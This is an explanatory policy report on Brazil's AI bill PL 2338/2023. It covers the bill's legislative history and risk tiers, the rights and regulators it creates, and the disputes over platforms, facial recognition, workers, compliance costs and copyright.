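# Brazil's Senate AI bill PL 2338/2023: expert assessments and international influence

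## What did the Senate pass, and where does the bill stand now?

PL (Projeto de Lei) 2338/2023 is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Federal Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, must also vote on the bill before it can become law, but almost two years later it has not done so. Like the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which commentators most often compare it to, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, attaches extra duties to a longer list of sensitive uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and places light obligations on most other systems. It also gives rights to people affected by AI systems and creates a network of regulators under the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

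### From the jurists' committee to the floor vote

Congress had several AI bills before this one, most of them statements of principles and guidelines. According to The Brazilian Report, senators worried that one of these was moving too fast and was not robust enough, and the Senate appointed a committee of legal experts to write a replacement. Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice led the committee through 2022, and it delivered a report with a new draft law that December. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then Senate president, turned the draft into a bill, which Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill No. 2338 of 2023 regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* dates to 3 May 2023.

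In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' work alongside the competing bills. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and proposes the wording for a vote. He produced new versions of the bill in June and July 2024, then on 28 November and 3 December. Senators filed nearly 200 amendments in committee.

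The last dispute was over information integrity, the bill's term for an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that government and opposition disagreed over passages requiring AI systems to respect information integrity and counter disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, and the CTIA approved the bill on 5 December by symbolic vote. This procedure is for agreed texts, and members do not register individual votes. Late changes in committee also removed online platforms' recommendation systems from the high-risk list and dropped some protections for workers.

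The full Senate passed the bill five days later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators as opposed (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) but gives no count of those in favour. Gomes recommended rejecting every floor amendment that its author had not withdrawn, and the Senate agreed, apart from a wording change in Article 44. Seven other AI bills were archived. The Senate sent its text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

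### How the Senate text works

Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, the opinion filed on 3 December 2024, sets out the bill article by article. The version that passed a week later differs in places: Gomes gave up some passages, Article 44 was reworded, and the committee accepted an amendment, which Gomes had rejected two days earlier, that leaves the regulation of online content to a separate law. The draft's main provisions on roles, risk tiers and rights match those in *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, the Chamber of Deputies' summary of what the Senate passed.

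The bill defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In its chart of the Senate text, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law firm Campos Thomaz interprets this as covering "virtually any software". The heavier duties depend on what a system is used for, so the breadth of the definition matters less than it may seem. Article 1 excludes private, non-commercial use by individuals, systems built and used solely for national defence, and research and testing before release, although tests in real conditions remain covered.

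The bill places duties on developers, distributors and deployers. A developer builds or commissions a system to sell it or to use it in a service under its own name. A distributor makes the system available for others to deploy. A deployer (aplicador) uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. If a retailer screens job applicants with software licensed through a reseller, the software company is the developer, the reseller is the distributor and the retailer is the deployer. Under Article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the duties of a developer. Several senators wanted to exclude changes of purpose alone from this rule, but Gomes refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

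The risk tiers work as follows.

| Tier | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk (Article 13) | Ban on development and use, with stated exceptions | Autonomous weapons; universal scoring of citizens by public authorities, where illegitimate or disproportionate; systems that induce people to harm themselves or others |
| High risk (Article 14) | Extra duties for companies and public bodies, extra rights for affected people | Hiring and dismissal; eligibility for essential services; medical diagnosis where there is a relevant risk to health |
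| Everything else | General duties and basic rights | Systems outside the two lists |

Article 13 bans real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition, except in four situations. Police may use it in a criminal investigation if a judge authorises it beforehand, there are reasonable signs of the suspect's involvement, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor. They may also use it to look for victims, missing people or people in grave and imminent danger. The third exception covers people caught in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, in which case a judge must be notified immediately. The fourth covers recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants.

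Article 14 lists twelve high-risk purposes, which also include student admissions, the triage of emergency calls, some uses in courts and policing, and border control. A system is not high-risk if it serves only as an intermediate tool that does not influence the decision, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Regulators can add to the list after public participation and an analysis of the regulatory impact. Gomes argued that a fixed list would become outdated as the technology changed and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. The draft requires regulators to hear affected industries and provide a transition period when they add a new use.

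#### Rights and assessments

Article 5 gives everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, the right to know that they are interacting with one, to have their privacy and data protected, and not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination. Article 6 adds three rights for people affected by high-risk systems. They can ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, contest it and request a review, and have a human carry out that review. The applicant whom the retailer's software rejected could use all three before the regulator or in court, alone or in a collective action.

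These added rights have limits. An explanation must respect trade secrets, and the right to human review depends on context, risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 separately requires human supervision of high-risk systems while they operate. Where supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company or public body must use effective alternatives instead.

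The bill provides for two kinds of assessment. One, the preliminary assessment, is a simplified self-assessment that sorts a system by risk before its release or use. Earlier versions made it compulsory. Gomes made it a good practice that can earn a company more lenient treatment if it later faces a penalty, but according to the Câmara dos Deputados summary, it remains compulsory for generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio, video or code). Skipping the assessment doesn't exempt a company from the high-risk duties, which depend on how the system is used. Regulators can also ask to see an assessment, and they can move a system to another risk tier after hearing the company.

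The algorithmic impact assessment is the more demanding of the two, and Article 25 makes it compulsory for high-risk systems. The developer or deployer, depending on its role, must record the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the harm, and how well those measures work. Developers share the result with their sector's regulator. Public bodies must stop using a system if the assessment identifies risks that they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce.

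High-risk systems carry further duties, including testing, documentation and steps against discriminatory bias. The developer keeps the records the deployer needs to comply, so in the hiring example neither the retailer nor its supplier could simply blame the other. Separate obligations apply to generative AI and to general-purpose AI systems, which build on models trained on large datasets and can do many kinds of task. Synthetic content must carry an identifier that lets people check its origin. Where there is systemic risk, which the bill defines as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights, developers must also describe the model, document its risks and summarise the training data. The Senate text adds copyright rules, including payment to rights holders.

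#### Regulators and penalties

Enforcement falls to the SIA, a system of existing regulators that the ANPD coordinates but does not outrank. Palma's (2025) legal opinion on this arrangement, *Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA*, describes the ANPD as running the system, issuing general rules for the whole country and acting as "residual" regulator for activities that have no regulator of their own. Where a sectoral regulator exists, it takes precedence on technical questions, specifies which systems in its field count as high-risk and receives the impact assessments. The health regulator would therefore presumably be the first to oversee a diagnostic tool, although the bill leaves it to the executive branch to name the sectoral authorities.

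The other two bodies in the SIA are a permanent council for cooperation among regulators (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). One senator proposed adding three representatives of business confederations. Gomes rejected the proposal because the SIA is meant to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors of society.

Penalties include warnings, fines, and the suspension or prohibition of data processing. Article 50 caps fines at R$50 million per infraction and, for a private company, at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

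### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the work plan that the committee received on 27 May 2025, set out public hearings from June to September, followed by Ribeiro's report and then debate and a vote in committee. The first hearing was to cover the definition of an AI system and the merits of different regulatory models, so the Chamber evidently did not plan to approve the Senate's choices without scrutiny.

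By December 2025 the presidency had sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA. Marques Junior (2025) pointed out in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a request for a legal opinion within the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, that this bill alters what PL 2338/2023 provides. It also changes the name of the Senate's system from one for "regulation and governance" to one for "development, regulation and governance". The institutional part of the Senate text is therefore open to revision by two routes at once.

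On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the bill. He said the Chamber was still drafting its version and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). The talks matter because, under the constitution, any amendments the Chamber makes to a bill that began in the Senate go back to the senators for another vote. Agreeing in advance would presumably spare both houses a dispute later.

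On 16 July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. According to the article, this left companies without a general AI law while they had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), published on 25 August during the campaign, still named Deputy Ribeiro as rapporteur and quoted him urging Brazil not to miss its opportunity in the digital economy.

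The bill was still stalled in the Chamber after the elections, according to a report of 23 November 2026. The Chamber passed a digital markets bill on 3 December 2026, but that is a separate measure and does not advance PL 2338/2023.

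## Does the Senate text protect people from harmful AI?

The Senate text gives people substantial protection when an AI system helps to decide whether they get a job, a benefit or a university place. It does much less for people harmed by what an online platform's algorithms show them, because the CTIA removed most of the relevant provisions days before the Senate vote. Rights groups also object to the exceptions for police facial recognition and to the loss of safeguards for workers. They are mostly asking the Chamber, where the bill is still pending, to amend the text rather than reject it.

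### What Data Privacy Brasil defends

Zanatta and Rielli (2024) assessed the bill in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that had helped draft it. The group's co-director, Bruno Bioni, contributed to the jurists' committee behind the original bill, so the assessment comes from people with a stake in the result. It covers the version that the CTIA approved before the floor vote, but the full Senate passed that version almost unchanged, so the analysis also applies to the Senate text.

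They found that the bill still protected fundamental rights and urged both houses to pass it without weakening it further. The strengths they cited included enforceable rights, the list of banned uses, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and the regulators' power to add new high-risk uses. These features had been in doubt in 2021 and 2022, when much of the private sector wanted a law of principles with no risk-based rules. Data Privacy Brasil told the Senate that such a law would be ineffective.

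The power to add high-risk uses came under pressure again in 2024, and Zanatta and Rielli suspected that some of the pressure came from the federal government. The government was divided, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo. The official position favoured an open list, but the development ministry wanted more legal certainty to attract investment.

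A job applicant rejected by a screening system would benefit from most of what the group defends, because hiring is on the high-risk list. She has all three high-risk rights (explanation, challenge and human review), and under the wording published by Brazil's National Congress (2024), the employer must tell her how to use them. The explanation must be free, in simple language and provided within a reasonable time. She can also require the correction of any unlawful discriminatory bias. If she sues, the judge must shift the burden of proof when she is the weaker party or when how the system works would make her case excessively hard to prove.

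The employer's one possible defense is to invoke the exemption for intermediate tools and narrow procedural tasks, claiming that its software only sorted applications for a human recruiter. This argument should fail in most cases of real screening, because a ranking that determines whose application the recruiter reads influences the outcome.

### Recommendation systems and free expression

The CTIA's most disputed cuts concerned online platforms. An earlier version classified as high-risk the systems that automatically curate, recommend and distribute content, which include the algorithms of YouTube, TikTok, X and Meta. Gomes removed them from the list. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the 5 December meeting, he considered the provision too generic and feared its imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression. He also rejected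 a proposal aimed at platforms that minors can use, arguing that Article 13 already protected children.

Two further changes limited what regulators could do later. The CTIA deleted risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from Article 15's criteria for adding high-risk uses. It also added Article 77, under which only specific legislation may regulate aspects of online content that could affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content.

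Senator Marcos Rogério (2024) proposed Article 77 in *Emenda Nº (ao PL 2338/2023)* and defended it on legal grounds. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has incorporated into its law, allows restrictions on expression only if they are expressly provided for by law, serve a legitimate aim such as public order, and are necessary and proportionate. Rogério concluded that legislators must set any such limits on AI moderation and recommendation, and that regulators cannot do so through secondary rules. In committee, he added that somebody would have to decide which information counted as reliable or accurate, and he feared that the executive would end up running a "ministry of truth".

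This argument has some force against the old Article 15, which would have let regulators extend the high-risk list on the basis of information integrity, a very open concept. Even Zanatta, whose group supports the bill, told Núcleo that specialists had no uniform understanding of the term. The argument is weaker against naming recommendation systems in Article 14, because Congress would have made that decision by statute. High-risk status also brings duties such as testing, documentation and impact assessment, rather than orders to remove particular posts.

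Senator Humberto Costa called the disagreement artificial. He said the bill dealt with those who produce AI systems, not those who spread false news, and that a person who asks a system for an article should be able to trust the information in it. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders likewise told Rainforest Journalism Fund's reporters that the aim was to make systems more reliable, and that the principle was not a tool for forcing platforms to moderate individual content.

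Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised Gomes's report but said he wanted the full Senate to reconsider the amendments behind these cuts. According to the Senate's official record, the parties then withdrew all their requests for separate votes, so the full Senate never voted on the cuts individually.

An expert interviewed by Brasil de Fato thought the deletions might make little difference, because Article 2 still lists information integrity among the law's foundations. Companies must also still report serious incidents that violate it. This view seems too optimistic about social media feeds. For example, regulators can in principle list any system that may harm children's development, but a platform has grounds under Article 77 to argue that this power doesn't extend to its recommendations.

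#### Why the gap is wider in Brazil than in the EU

The EU AI Act does not classify social media recommendation as high-risk either. Mendes and Kira (2023) explained in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* that the same omission matters more in Brazil because the EU had a separate law, the Digital Services Act, that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Brazil had no comparable law, and its own platform bill, PL 2630/2020, had stalled.

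Mendes and Kira were writing about an earlier draft, and Laura Schertel Mendes had helped lead the jurists' committee, but later events strengthened their point. In 2024, the CTIA left recommendation systems to specific legislation, and Congress shelved the main candidate for that legislation, PL 2630 (Martins, 2025, *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*).

Brazil has since filled part of the gap. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court widened platforms' liability for what their users post, and later that year Congress passed an online safety law for children. While the children's bill was still before Congress, Itabira Online reported that it required platforms to take "reasonable" measures to keep minors away from illegal or unsuitable content, supervised by an autonomous national authority. Neither change appears to replace the duties that recommendation systems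 would have had towards users of all ages if they had been classed as high-risk.

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 civil society organisations, wants the Chamber to restore those duties. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, its August 2025 briefing for deputies, responds to the reasoning behind Article 77 by arguing that governing this kind of AI system differs from regulating platforms and so belongs in an AI law. The proposed wording covers only large-scale systems that aim to maximise time and engagement and that could pose relevant risks to fundamental rights. This would address at least part of Gomes's complaint that the old provision was too generic.

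Suppose a feed keeps recommending content that worsens a user's eating disorder. The Senate text protects her much less than it protects the job applicant.

| What she could demand | Rejected job applicant | User harmed by a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that she is dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, unless Article 77 excludes feeds |
| An explanation of the result | Yes, subject to trade secrets | No |
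| A challenge and human review | Yes, within technical limits | No |
| A compulsory impact assessment with public conclusions | Yes, subject to trade secrets | No |
| Compensation in court | Yes | Yes |

The user's main remedy is to claim damages after the harm. She could rely on the consumer code or the Civil Code, and the rule on shifting the burden of proof could also help her. But the bill would give her no right to find out why the system chose that content for her, which is probably what she would most need to know before suing.

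### Bans and their exceptions

The user might also turn to Article 13, which bans systems that induce people to harm themselves. Zanatta and Rielli interpret this ban broadly, applying it to chatbots that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They mention a 14-year-old in the United States who died after using one compulsively. But the article only covers systems built "for the purpose of" causing such behaviour, so a company that designs a chatbot or a feed to hold people's attention could say that it never meant to hurt anyone. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that intention is subjective and hard to prove, and wants the ban to depend on the harm instead.

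The same wording applies to tools that produce child sexual abuse material, so the ban might not cover a tool made for another purpose. Article 13 also requires developers to take measures against the use of their systems for banned purposes. This requirement should cover a general image generator that people misuse, but it is weaker than a ban.

The rules on predicting crime are also unclear. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. Article 14, however, classifies authorities' profiling of individuals to predict offences as high-risk rather than banning it. The articles seem to overlap, and a public body would presumably rely on the more lenient one. The Coalizão wants all such prediction banned, along with most emotion recognition, which it compares to the scientific racism of the criminologist Cesare Lombroso.

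#### Live facial recognition

Data Privacy Brasil opposed police use of live facial recognition throughout 2024, while supporting the bill as a whole. The Coalizão wants to remove all four exceptions and ban the technology outright for public security. It argues that the exceptions legalise much of what Brazilian police already do, and cites press reports of a man detained by mistake at a stadium and of an elderly man whom a São Paulo system confused with a fugitive rapist. Black Brazilians bear most of the risk. According to Mendes and Kira, they made up 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019, though that figure does not show how many of the arrests were wrong.

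The exception for arrest warrants looks especially broad. Unlike the exceptions for investigations and for people caught in the act, it has no threshold for the seriousness of the crime, and a system has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one wanted person.

The Coalizão also complains of a "normative limbo", because Article 13 does not specify the risk tier of the permitted uses or the governance rules they must follow. This is only partly right, since Article 13 requires any permitted use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and requires a public official to review the algorithm's inferences. Article 23 requires an algorithmic impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification. These safeguards could reduce mistaken arrests if police forces apply them properly, but they do not address the objection that the police should not be scanning crowds at all.

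### Checks before release

Another late cut removed an article on generative AI. The previous version of the bill required developers to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information before putting a generative system on the market. Gomes deleted the whole article on free-expression grounds, even though it also covered other risks, such as those to the environment.

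Part of the duty remains in the compulsory preliminary assessment for generative systems and in the documentation required where there is systemic risk. Removing the rest therefore matters most for generative systems that fall below the systemic-risk threshold and have no high-risk use. Their developers must classify the risk but no longer have a specific duty to reduce it before release.

For most other systems, the preliminary assessment is now voluntary. BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* reports that the consumer organisation Idec criticised this change shortly before the committee vote, saying it weakens supervision and the prevention of harm. Gomes told the committee that he had relaxed the rules out of respect for economic freedom. The Coalizão replies that a compulsory assessment would not hold back innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing before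 release. The bill would also let regulators simplify or waive the assessment for small companies and startups.

The high-risk duties apply either way, so the change matters mainly when it is unclear whether a system is high-risk. Credit scoring, for instance, is no longer named on the high-risk list, and the Coalizão wants it restored because studies have found a high risk of unfair discrimination. A lender's system could still fall under the item on access to essential private services, but the lender can now decide that it doesn't without recording its reasons. A regulator may ask for an assessment later, but only if it knows the system exists.

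### Protections for workers

Workers lost their main collective safeguards in the version of 28 November. Gomes removed rules meant to limit mass layoffs, as well as workers' right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli attribute the change to requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which had opposed trade unions on the issue.

Article 58 now requires regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines to reduce job displacement, improve health and safety, support collective bargaining and encourage training. The article itself would therefore give employers no new obligation to staff they plan to replace with AI. Senator Rogério still wanted to delete the provision as excessive bureaucracy, while Costa wanted stronger protection. Gomes rejected both proposals, arguing that the text offered minimum guarantees and left the executive to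 develop the policy.

Individual workers keep more rights than this suggests. Costa told the committee about app workers who lose their access without learning why, and called for a right to human review of such decisions. The high-risk list already includes dismissal, performance evaluation and access to self-employment, so these workers could probably claim the same explanation and review as the job applicant. However, they cannot take part in the assessment of the system before it affects them.

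### What is known about the lobbying

Industry groups and technology companies had access to the people writing the bill. The development ministry confirmed to Núcleo that it had met CNI, which also took its proposals directly to the Senate. In March 2024 a delegation including senators travelled to Washington. According to Martins, it met US officials, think tanks and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the senators later submitted dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some identically worded.

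Identical wording suggests a common source but does not identify it. People in the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments, but Núcleo's report does not name them or trace any amendment to a company. Núcleo requested the list of visitors to the Senate during the CTIA's final days. The Senate refused, saying that visitors' names were personal data, although the Chamber answers similar requests.

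Several observers go further and attribute the result to lobbying. Reporters Without Borders said that pressure from technology companies and far-right parties led to the removal of moderation and recommendation systems from the bill. Brasil de Fato blamed an earlier failure to get the bill through committee on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, together with resistance on the right. Lobbying is a plausible explanation, since the cuts matched what the companies wanted. But opposition senators had their own reasons to resist anything they regarded as censorship, and there is not enough evidence to separate the two influences.

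The companies were also less visible than in the fight over PL 2630, when Google used its Brazilian homepage to oppose the bill and Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. This time the sector worked mainly through associations, law firms and lobbying groups. It did not get everything it wanted. Gomes rejected the closed list of high-risk uses that CNI and the technology companies had sought, and he kept the duty to pay copyright holders.

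## Does it ask too much of companies, and can its copyright rules work?

Counting the Senate text's duties exaggerates the burden on companies, and critics who call that burden excessive rely largely on such a count. A private developer would face only slightly more duties than under the EU AI Act, though a reseller would face noticeably more. Brazil's main industry confederation accepts most of the text. Copyright is the harder problem, especially for small developers. The bill requires developers to pay for the works they train on but does not specify how to find the owners and agree on a price.

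### What the count of duties shows

Martins reported that the bill had 56 obligations, more than half of them falling equally on developers, distributors and deployers, while most EU obligations fall on developers alone. The figure came from ITS Rio, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, whose *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) covered the draft of 28 November 2024 and counted 39 obligations in the EU AI Act. ITS Rio repeated the comparison with the Senate text in June 2025. The new *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) listed 68 obligations in the bill and 43 in the EU act, with 34 of the 68 binding all three roles.

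The researchers adapted a table the privacy association IAPP had made for the EU law. They gave each duty a row, marked which roles it binds, and sorted the duties into four groups: any use of AI (14), high-risk use (31), generative AI (9) and public-sector use (14).

The total depends heavily on how finely each table divides the articles. Article 18 takes up four rows in the first table and thirteen in the second. The EU total rises from 39 in the first to 43 in the second, although the EU had not changed its law. The first table also includes items that are not company duties, such as the criteria regulators use to add high-risk uses. The second drops these but still treats the preliminary assessment as a duty for every system, although Gomes had made it voluntary for most.

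No private company would face all 68 duties, because 14 apply only to public-sector use. Counting the remaining duties by role gives a fairer comparison. A private developer of a generative, high-risk system would have at most 46 duties, against 41 in the EU. Five of the 46 concern copyright, and without them the totals would match. A distributor would have up to 22, against 14 in the EU, so distributors have better grounds for complaint than developers. The retailer that screens job applicants would have 29 as a deployer.

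None of this measures cost. Displaying a standard icon counts as much as keeping an algorithmic impact assessment up to date. ITS Rio itself calls the research exploratory.

ITS Rio's *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) then applied the same count to 37 projects in the federal government's AI plan. It classed 20 as probably high-risk, with up to 59 or 68 duties each, and concluded that Congress was slowing what the executive wanted to accelerate. ITS Rio describes these figures as ceilings, and some look far too high. A project that estimates the weight of cattle with a 3D camera gets 14 duties, five of them about copyright. A tool that transcribes remote medical consultations gets 68, although it might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. ITS Rio's point about money is stronger, because the government's plan sets aside nothing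 for compliance and 33 of the 37 projects are for the public sector.

### What companies want changed

The industry confederation CNI, which won several cuts in the Senate, now supports the text with reservations. CNI's *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (2026) praises the voluntary preliminary assessment, the focus of governance duties on high-risk systems and the wider powers of sectoral regulators. CNI still wants objective criteria for adding systems to the high-risk list and removing them. It also asks for a second level of appeal against penalties, a ban on overlapping sanctions and a chance to correct a breach after a warning.

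Other business groups also want an AI law, but a lighter one. According to Zanatta and Rielli, when Gomes presented his report in December 2024, he cited the support of the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP. The Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG (2025), complained that the lack of a specific AI law was creating legal uncertainty for companies.

Technology companies have more specific objections. At a Chamber hearing on 16 September 2025, summarised by Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) in *Informação Técnica*, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil criticised the duties on general-purpose AI. A company may sell access to the same language model to both a shop and a hospital, and only the customer controls the final risk. Goudinho feared that Article 25 would make the developer responsible for an impact assessment that depends on how the customer uses the model.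 Article 25 partly addresses this concern, because it bases each company's share of the assessment on its role and lets companies request the information they need from one another.

His complaint about startups is harder to answer, because the bill provides for lighter treatment of them but leaves the details to future regulation. A founder cannot yet tell which duties the company would be exempt from.

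There is little evidence on what compliance with the bill would cost. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) estimates that complying with European rules costs a small or medium-sized European firm with a high-risk system €50,000 to €500,000 on average. Neither ITS Rio nor CNI estimates the cost of complying with the Brazilian bill.

The article also calls the maximum fine of R$50 million a death sentence for a startup, comparing it with typical early funding rounds of R$10 million to R$50 million for Brazilian AI firms in 2024. But under the 2% revenue cap, a startup with R$10 million in revenue would risk at most R$200,000 per infraction, though a ban on processing data could hurt it much more.

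Part of the government wants to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again, reversing a change that industry welcomed. Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management proposed this at the September hearing, along with an official simplified method within two years. He also wanted small municipalities to get the same flexibility as startups.

### Room for small firms, and regulators to provide it

Supporters of the bill reply that it already gives small firms room to experiment. It exempts research and testing before release, as long as the firm follows consumer, environmental and data protection law. A firm can also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where it tests a system for a limited period under an agreed plan while the regulator sets aside some of its own rules. Zanatta and Rielli point out that sectoral regulators must give priority to small businesses, startups and research institutions.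 This will help only if regulators open enough sandboxes, and the bill leaves the procedures to them.

Another reply is that companies would mostly deal with regulators they already know. A bank would answer to the Central Bank rather than to a new AI agency. Businesses pressed for this arrangement in 2024 because they did not want power concentrated in a single authority.

Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, doubted at the September hearing that the bill's oversight system would work. She argued that no central agency, including the ANPD, could know enough to regulate every field that lacks its own regulator. She also expected conflicts between the ANPD and sectoral agencies, and thought the bill should state the sectoral agencies' leading role more explicitly. She proposed assigning fields without a regulator to the ministries and rotating the coordination of the SIA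 every two years.

Giving sectoral regulators precedence on technical questions answers part of this, but it does not help companies that have no such regulator. The ANPD would probably oversee both the retailer's hiring software and a small developer's language model, so it would need to understand recruitment as well as model training. Kaufman's alternative has a similar weakness, because the ministries would have to create new departments for the task.

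Two regulators could also fail to coordinate. If a hospital's diagnostic tool mishandled patient data, the health regulator and the ANPD might both want to act, which helps explain why CNI asked for a ban on overlapping sanctions. The head of the state technology company Serpro suggested a provisional SIA to start applying the law. Such a trial run could expose these conflicts early.

### How the copyright rules work

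Articles 62 to 66 give the owners of protected works three main powers over AI developers. Article 62 requires developers to publish, on an easily accessible website, a summary of the protected works they used, subject to trade secrets. Owners can also prohibit uses that conflict with their interests. A developer that removes a work from its database only after training remains liable for any damage.

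Article 65 gives copyright owners a third power, the right to be paid by companies that use their protected works in mining (the automated analysis of large collections), training or development. The two sides negotiate directly or collectively, and they can agree on free use. Any payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the company's size and the effects on competition.

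Copyright owners qualify for payment if they are Brazilians or foreigners domiciled in Brazil. Owners domiciled abroad qualify only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

Under an exception in Article 63, scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may mine protected works to research and develop AI systems. They must have lawful access, no commercial purpose and a real need for the material, and they must not harm the owners' economic interests. In *Audiência Pública*, his slides for a Senate hearing, the copyright scholar Luca Schirru asked about journalism, which the list omits. A newsroom building its own document-search tool could not rely on the exception, even if it never sold the tool.

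### Who supports them and who doesn't

Creators and publishers campaigned for these rules. In an April 2024 letter, available from the music industry body Pro-Música Brasil (2024), audiovisual, publishing and news groups asked senators to protect their rights. A later article by Pro-Música Brasil (2024) said that Gomes had accepted their suggestions. Caetano Veloso, Fernanda Torres and other well-known artists also wrote to the senators. A presentation to the Chamber in support of the rules, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* (2025), went beyond the economic case and described copyright as a fundamental guarantee that Congress cannot abolish even by amending the constitution.

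News publishers have an urgent financial reason to want payment. *Avanço da IA corrói financiamento do jornalismo profissional no Brasil* (Pordeus León, 2026) reported that AI summaries in search engines are reducing visits to news sites and the income that depends on them. It is unclear whether the Senate text would compensate for this loss. Article 65 refers to mining, training and development, but a search engine may retrieve a new article to answer a question without training a model on it.

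A recent court case also shows why publishers might not want to bargain alone. Meta had changed its commercial terms to require news outlets using its networks to give it unrestricted access to their content for AI. Newspaper, magazine and broadcasting associations sued, and on 3 November 2026 a São Paulo court barred Meta from using journalistic material without authorisation and from punishing outlets that refused the terms. GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego* describes the case, though the article is from O Globo, a newspaper that stands to gain from payment. The right to negotiate collectively matters because free negotiation means little if one side can cut off the other's audience.

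Critics fear the rules will hold back Brazilian AI. Kaufman warned that Articles 62 to 66, as they stand, could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil. She also stressed the need to train models in Portuguese, because systems such as ChatGPT lack depth on Brazilian culture. Her prediction seems too strong, since the bill adjusts payment to the developer's size and allows free licences. But she is right that restricting access to Brazilian works could leave models with less information about Brazil.

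Copyright scholars are trying to reconcile these aims. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, listed fair pay for authors, the inclusion of Brazilian culture in AI and freedom to innovate as goals that everyone shares. Sérgio Branco, a director of ITS Rio, was more sceptical of using copyright for this purpose. In *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2025), he described it as a nineteenth-century system built on restricting access. But at a congressional debate in August 2026, he said that transparency about training data was essential to trust in AI and should not serve rights holders alone, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

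CNI instead proposes that developers be allowed to train on works unless the owners limit access, and that private databases offer licensed material in return for collective payment. Both this model and the Senate text let owners refuse and bargain together. However, owners who say nothing would apparently receive no payment under CNI's model, while the Senate text still entitles them to it.

### A small firm and 300 news sites

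Suppose a ten-person company in Recife wants to sell a model that answers questions about Brazilian business. It plans to train the model on two million articles from 200 Brazilian and 100 foreign news sites.

The bill exempts research before release, but Article 65 requires payment for training, which normally happens before release. The most natural interpretation is that the company can experiment outside the AI law but owes payment once it sells the trained model. Existing copyright law would still apply in the meantime. The separate research exception would not cover the company, because its purpose is commercial.

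Next, the company has to work out who owns the articles it has. A single news page can contain a reporter's text, an agency story and a freelancer's photograph, each with a different owner. The company also has to decide how much detail to publish in its summary. A list of 300 sites would be easy to produce, but a freelancer could not tell from it whether the company had used her work. A list of two million articles would be more informative but much harder to compile, and it might reveal trade secrets. The bill leaves the level of detail to later regulation.

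Some publishers may refuse to let a company train an AI model on their articles. If they refuse before training, the company can delete the articles from its database, but deleting them after training does not remove what the model has already learned, and the company may still owe damages. The company would be wise to ask first, but without a common register of refusals, it would have to check every site separately.

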